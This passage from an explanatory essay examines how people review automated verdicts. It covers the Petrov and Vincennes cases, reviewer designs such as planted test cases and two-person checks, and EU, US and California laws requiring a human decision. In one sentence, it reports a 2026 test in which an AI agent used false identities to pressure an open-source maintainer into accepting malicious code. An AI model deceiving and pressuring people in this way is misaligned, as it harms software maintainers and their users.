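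Petrov later said he was far from certain. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and imperfect. He had the competence that review requires, since he understood both the threat and the system. However, his superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date during the crisis, and an officer who expected to be punished for a wrong refusal might have passed the alarm on. His decision is famous because it was right, so it can't show how often other officers would have done the same.

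In the last case, people misread correct data from the machine. On 3 July 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the ship's correct identification of a civilian airliner. The US Navy's inquiry supports the narrower conclusion that crew members reported the aircraft as descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might, when the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing.

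The crew of the USS Vincennes had about seven minutes between the take-off of Iran Air Flight 655 and the missile launch, and they were fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. The captain had authority to hold fire and access to correct information, but he received it through people who expected an attack. Adding a reviewer who relied on the same spoken reports would have changed little. A reviewer with no other duties who read the altitude directly from the display might have caught the mistake.

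Refusing is easier for someone who doesn't have to decide within minutes. In July 2026, a test agent using false identities pressured an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, and he refused. Maintainers can usually leave a contribution unmerged for as long as they like, but an officer facing an incoming aircraft can't wait. One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would give in to such pressure.

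### Judging before seeing the verdict

A reviewer can record her own judgement before she sees the verifier's verdict. This gives her a reason to question a verdict that contradicts her judgement, and the organisation can see how often she changed her judgement after seeing the verdict and whether the change was an improvement.

The evidence for having reviewers judge before they see the advice is encouraging but incomplete. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the designs that best counter automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. But everyone in the West Point experiment judged the aircraft first, and some still switched to the wrong answer. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so it can't show how much judging first helped.

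Asking reviewers to judge an item before they see the verifier's verdict works poorly if the queue contains only flagged items, because they already know the verdict. A platform can avoid this by mixing in items that the verifier passed. Reviewers would then also catch some of the fakes that the verifier missed.

### Planted test cases

An organisation can add cases with known answers to a reviewer's queue, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. For example, a platform might wrongly flag a fictional seller and see whether the reviewer approves closing the seller's account.

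A few planted mistakes are enough to expose very poor review. If a reviewer approves half of all closures unread, she has at most about a 0.1% chance of blocking all of ten planted mistakes. Showing that a reviewer is very good takes many more. Even if she blocks 60 in a row, her true failure rate could still be nearly 5%.

Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert. Lyell and Coiera found that people rely less blindly on a system whose accuracy varies, which suggests that occasional visible mistakes help. But a reviewer who sees too many planted mistakes may start to reject correct flags.

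The tests measure a reviewer's accuracy well only if the planted mistakes resemble real ones. If the planted receipts are cruder than those of real fraudsters, the results will overstate how well the reviewer detects fraud. The test data must also be kept separate from anything that can trigger a real action, as the NORAD alarm showed.

### Two reviewers

If two reviewers must agree before the platform acts, it makes fewer wrongful closures but misses more fraud. In the earlier example, the platform is 80% sure of fraud, and a reviewer with a 10% error rate brings the average cost to 36. The next table adds a second reviewer with the same error rate, who sees only the closures the first approves.

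| Arrangement | Wrongful closures | Missed fraud | Reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 18 | 8 | 10 | 36 |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 2 | 15 | 17 | 34 |
| Two reviewers, the second repeating 60% of the first's wrongful approvals | 11 | 15 | 17 | 43 |

The second reviewer barely saves enough to cover her own cost here, even if her errors are independent. She saves more when a mistake does greater harm. If a wrongful closure cost 9,000 and the platform were 95% sure of fraud, two independent reviewers would reduce the average cost from about 65 to 41. This supports using two reviewers for arrests and other severe actions, and EU law requires two people for some face-recognition matches.

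The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's conclusion, so that their errors stay independent. People in the West Point experiment deferred to human advice almost as much as to advice from an algorithm. Ideally, the second reviewer would also use a different source. At Kenwood, three people reviewed the alert and agreed, and adding a fourth reviewer would not have made the principal notice the cancellation.

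### An independent channel of information

The best-supported measure is to give the reviewer and the verifier different jobs. In *AutoAnalysis*, human-AI combinations that divided the work performed better than other combinations, relative both to people alone and to the better of people or AI alone. The 2024 meta-analysis had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to rule out a loss. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their comparisons between kinds of experiment don't establish what caused the difference.

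In a benefits case, for example, the program would compare wage records and a caseworker would ask the claimant what happened.

A platform whose reviewers phone suppliers needs a rule for unanswered calls. A reviewer who can't reach the supplier has learned almost nothing about the seller, so the file should record that the check was not completed, rather than that a person has checked the case. The reviewer could then extend the hold for a limited time or try another source, such as the seller's bank.

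## Where the law requires a human decision

Several laws now require a person to make or review certain decisions, but few require that person to consult an independent source, such as by phoning someone. The laws differ in which decisions they cover, whether the person must act before or after the decision takes effect, what the person must do, and what happens if the person doesn't do it.

Suppose a courier for a delivery app leaves a parcel on a doorstep and photographs it as proof. A detector flags the photograph as AI-generated, and the platform closes his account the same evening. His rights depend on where he works and sometimes on whether he counts as an employee.

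| Rule | Decisions it covers | When a person must act | What the person must do | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Fully automated decisions with serious effects on someone | Before, or afterwards on request if an exception applies | Take a real part in the decision, or reconsider it | Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover; compensation |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Restricting, suspending or closing a platform worker's account | Before, and again on request | Make the decision | Fine of up to the GDPR maximum |
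| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) (EU) | Users' complaints about removed content or closed accounts | After | Supervise the handling of complaints | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) (EU) | Action based on a remote biometric identification | Before | Two people must confirm the match | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Due process (US Constitution) | Government decisions that take away liberty or property | Usually before, but afterwards in an emergency | Give the person a fair chance to respond | A court can overturn the decision |
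| SB 947 (California) | Disciplining or dismissing an employee | Before | Corroborate the system's output | $500 per violation |
| Directive 3000.09 (US Defense Department) | Use of autonomous weapons | Before activation, not before each strike | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No remedy for the person harmed |

### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The courier's loss of income would almost certainly qualify. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's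 explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

The platform might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each closure. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, makes this harder. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German court's account that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection, because a lender usually can't explain how the agency calculated a score.

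The ruling treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the woman's own case remained unsettled, because the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal.

If the delivery platform closes an account almost every time an outside company's detector gives a high score, that score may already count as the decision, even if an employee signs off afterwards. It isn't certain that the rule for credit scores extends this far, because a credit score predicts how a person will behave, whereas a detector's score describes a photograph. The "draws strongly" test is also difficult to apply. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer is deferring to the detector, so a court would have to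 look at what the reviewer actually did.

Guidance from EU data protection authorities requires that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token sign-off is not enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and found the human involvement little more than symbolic. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, also links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

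Article 22 remained in force in December 2026, but the European Commission has proposed loosening it. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would no longer treat automated decisions as generally prohibited, with only limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The UK has already replaced Article 22 with rules that allow most automated decisions if the person can ask for human intervention.

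### A person must close the account

The Platform Work Directive deals with the courier's case directly. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, even if the worker is self-employed. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the closure takes effect. If the courier asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.

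A token sign-off could satisfy Article 10(5), since an employee who clicks "approve" has arguably made the decision. But Article 10(2) also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems effectively, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems. Platforms may not punish staff for doing so. The directive covers three of the previous section's five conditions for effective review (competence, authority and no penalty for refusing) and arguably a fourth, time. It doesn't require the fifth, independent information, so the employee could look at the same doorstep photograph the detector analysed, agree with the detector and close the account without asking the customer whether the parcel arrived.

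The rule may also be too strict. Because it covers suspensions, software can't suspend the account even for an hour while somebody checks. The platform might instead delay payment for the disputed delivery, if that wouldn't harm the courier just as much.

A directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law before workers can enforce it against private companies. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. A courier in Milan can therefore rely on the new rule, while one in Berlin still depends mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission can take late governments to court, but this is slow. Germany's €34 million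 fine for its delay over an earlier directive on whistle-blowers came in 2025, more than three years after that directive's deadline.

### Complaints after the decision

The Digital Services Act lets online platforms use software to remove content or close accounts before a person reviews the decision. Under Article 20, users of all but small platforms have at least six months to complain about a removal or closure based on illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This duty has applied since February 2024.

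A supervisor may not have to read every complaint. A platform could have software draft thousands of rejections and ask an employee to approve them in batches, which might satisfy the law's wording even if no one took a fresh look at the evidence.

The courier probably can't use this procedure. The act defines an online platform as a service that publishes its users' information, and his photograph goes only to the delivery company and the customer. A marketplace seller who loses her account over a picture in a public listing has a better claim.

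### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the systems. Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from CCTV. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum from this two-person requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

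This rule makes it harder to blame the software for a wrongful arrest, but both people could still compare the same two photographs and make the same mistake. Something similar happened before Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit.

None of this applied in December 2026, because the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk rules for biometrics, employment and migration to 2 December 2027. Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării* reported the postponement when negotiators agreed to it. A related rule that already applies forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a live face-recognition match.

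The two-person rule wouldn't help the courier because the detector judges a photograph of a parcel, not his identity. But the detector would probably count as a high-risk employment system from December 2027 if the platform uses it to decide whom to dismiss. The platform would then have to assign oversight to competent people, but the act wouldn't require them to approve every closure.

### Hearings before and after government action

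The US Constitution forbids governments to take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts usually decide what this requires by using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he could work. He argued that they should have given him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

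1. the importance of what the person stands to lose
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far another safeguard would reduce it
3. the government's interests, including the cost of that safeguard

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It reasoned that medical reports were fairly reliable, that he could respond in writing, and that he would receive all the missed payments if he won later. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession after the benefits stopped. Back payments could not fully repair that harm. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on while they wait.

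The test resembles the earlier cost calculation for a suspected seller, although courts don't assign numbers to its factors. A token sign-off would do badly on the second factor because it would prevent few mistakes.

In an emergency, governments can act before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed the city to seize and destroy food that inspectors considered unfit to eat, because the owner could sue for damages afterwards. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) is closer to a case that relies on an AI detector, because New York racing officials suspended a trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Court accepted that a positive test could justify an immediate suspension, but ruled for the trainer because the state did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards.

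These cases would support a short hold based on a detector's result if a real hearing followed quickly. Due process binds only governments, so the cases wouldn't help the courier against a private company, but they would apply if a city revoked a licence he needed for his work.

### California's law on automated dismissal

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, and can't use the result if that person finds it inaccurate or can't corroborate it. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and that a person reviewed the decision.

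The law allows the person to corroborate the result with the same data that the system used. A manager could therefore comply by looking at the doorstep photograph again and agreeing that it seems synthetic. A manager as error-prone as the lay people in SLED-1400 would confirm more than a third of the detector's false accusations, even if her mistakes were unrelated to the detector's and she felt no pressure to agree. Rechecking the same data is much weaker than the corroboration that Scots law requires.

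National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", and employers will probably dispute its meaning in court. But once somebody shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

The penalty is small. If proper enquiries cost $50 per case, a $500 penalty deters an employer only if it expects to be penalised for more than one violation in ten. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which could deter employers more, but the law gives employees no separate right to sue.

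The courier is unlikely to benefit in any case, because SB 947 protects only employees and most app couriers in California are independent contractors. The version that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered contractors too, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, requires delivery apps to offer couriers an appeal after terminating their contracts, but doesn't require that a person decide it. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which SB 947 leaves in place, give contractors some further protection starting in January 2027.

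### Human judgment over weapons

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The required judgment therefore can't mean approving each strike, since a weapon that always needed approval wouldn't be autonomous under this definition.

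People exercise judgment earlier instead. Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before use, and a commander decides when and where to activate one. The directive does not specify how much judgment is "appropriate", so it can accommodate a missile defence system that has only seconds to react. It could also allow a commander to activate a weapon over a wide area without seeing the evidence the weapon later uses to select a person. The Platform Work Directive forbids a delivery platform from following the same approach, in which a manager would approve the detector and its threshold once, then let the software close accounts.

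### Looser or stricter rules

Businesses object mainly to how many tools and decisions these laws cover. When Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill, he complained of "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to "the most innocuous tools", as HR Dive reported. BSA, a software industry group, described SB 947 as "yet another framework" on top of existing and proposed rules. Overlapping notices cost money and may not prevent mistakes. A human decision can also delay an urgent response or replace an accurate verdict with a worse one.

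Supporters of stricter rules point to the harm to workers. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's main union federation, said in a press release from Senator McNerney's office that SB 947 would require human oversight of decisions affecting a worker's "paycheck or livelihood". Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites a Eurofound report in which more than 40% of platform workers in the EU report problems such as invasive surveillance and limited autonomy. In the same article, Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation argues that governments that fail to adopt the directive deny millions of workers their basic rights.

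Newsom's objection is a good reason to exempt a tool that sorts photographs or suggests delivery routes, but a much weaker reason to leave out contractors, who can lose their income just as suddenly as employees. A law could also be stricter without covering more decisions. It could apply only to dismissals and account closures but require the reviewer to check at least one source outside the disputed item. In the courier's case, that could mean asking the customer whether the parcel arrived. The customer might lie or not reply, so the law would need to specify what the platform may do when the check is inconclusive.
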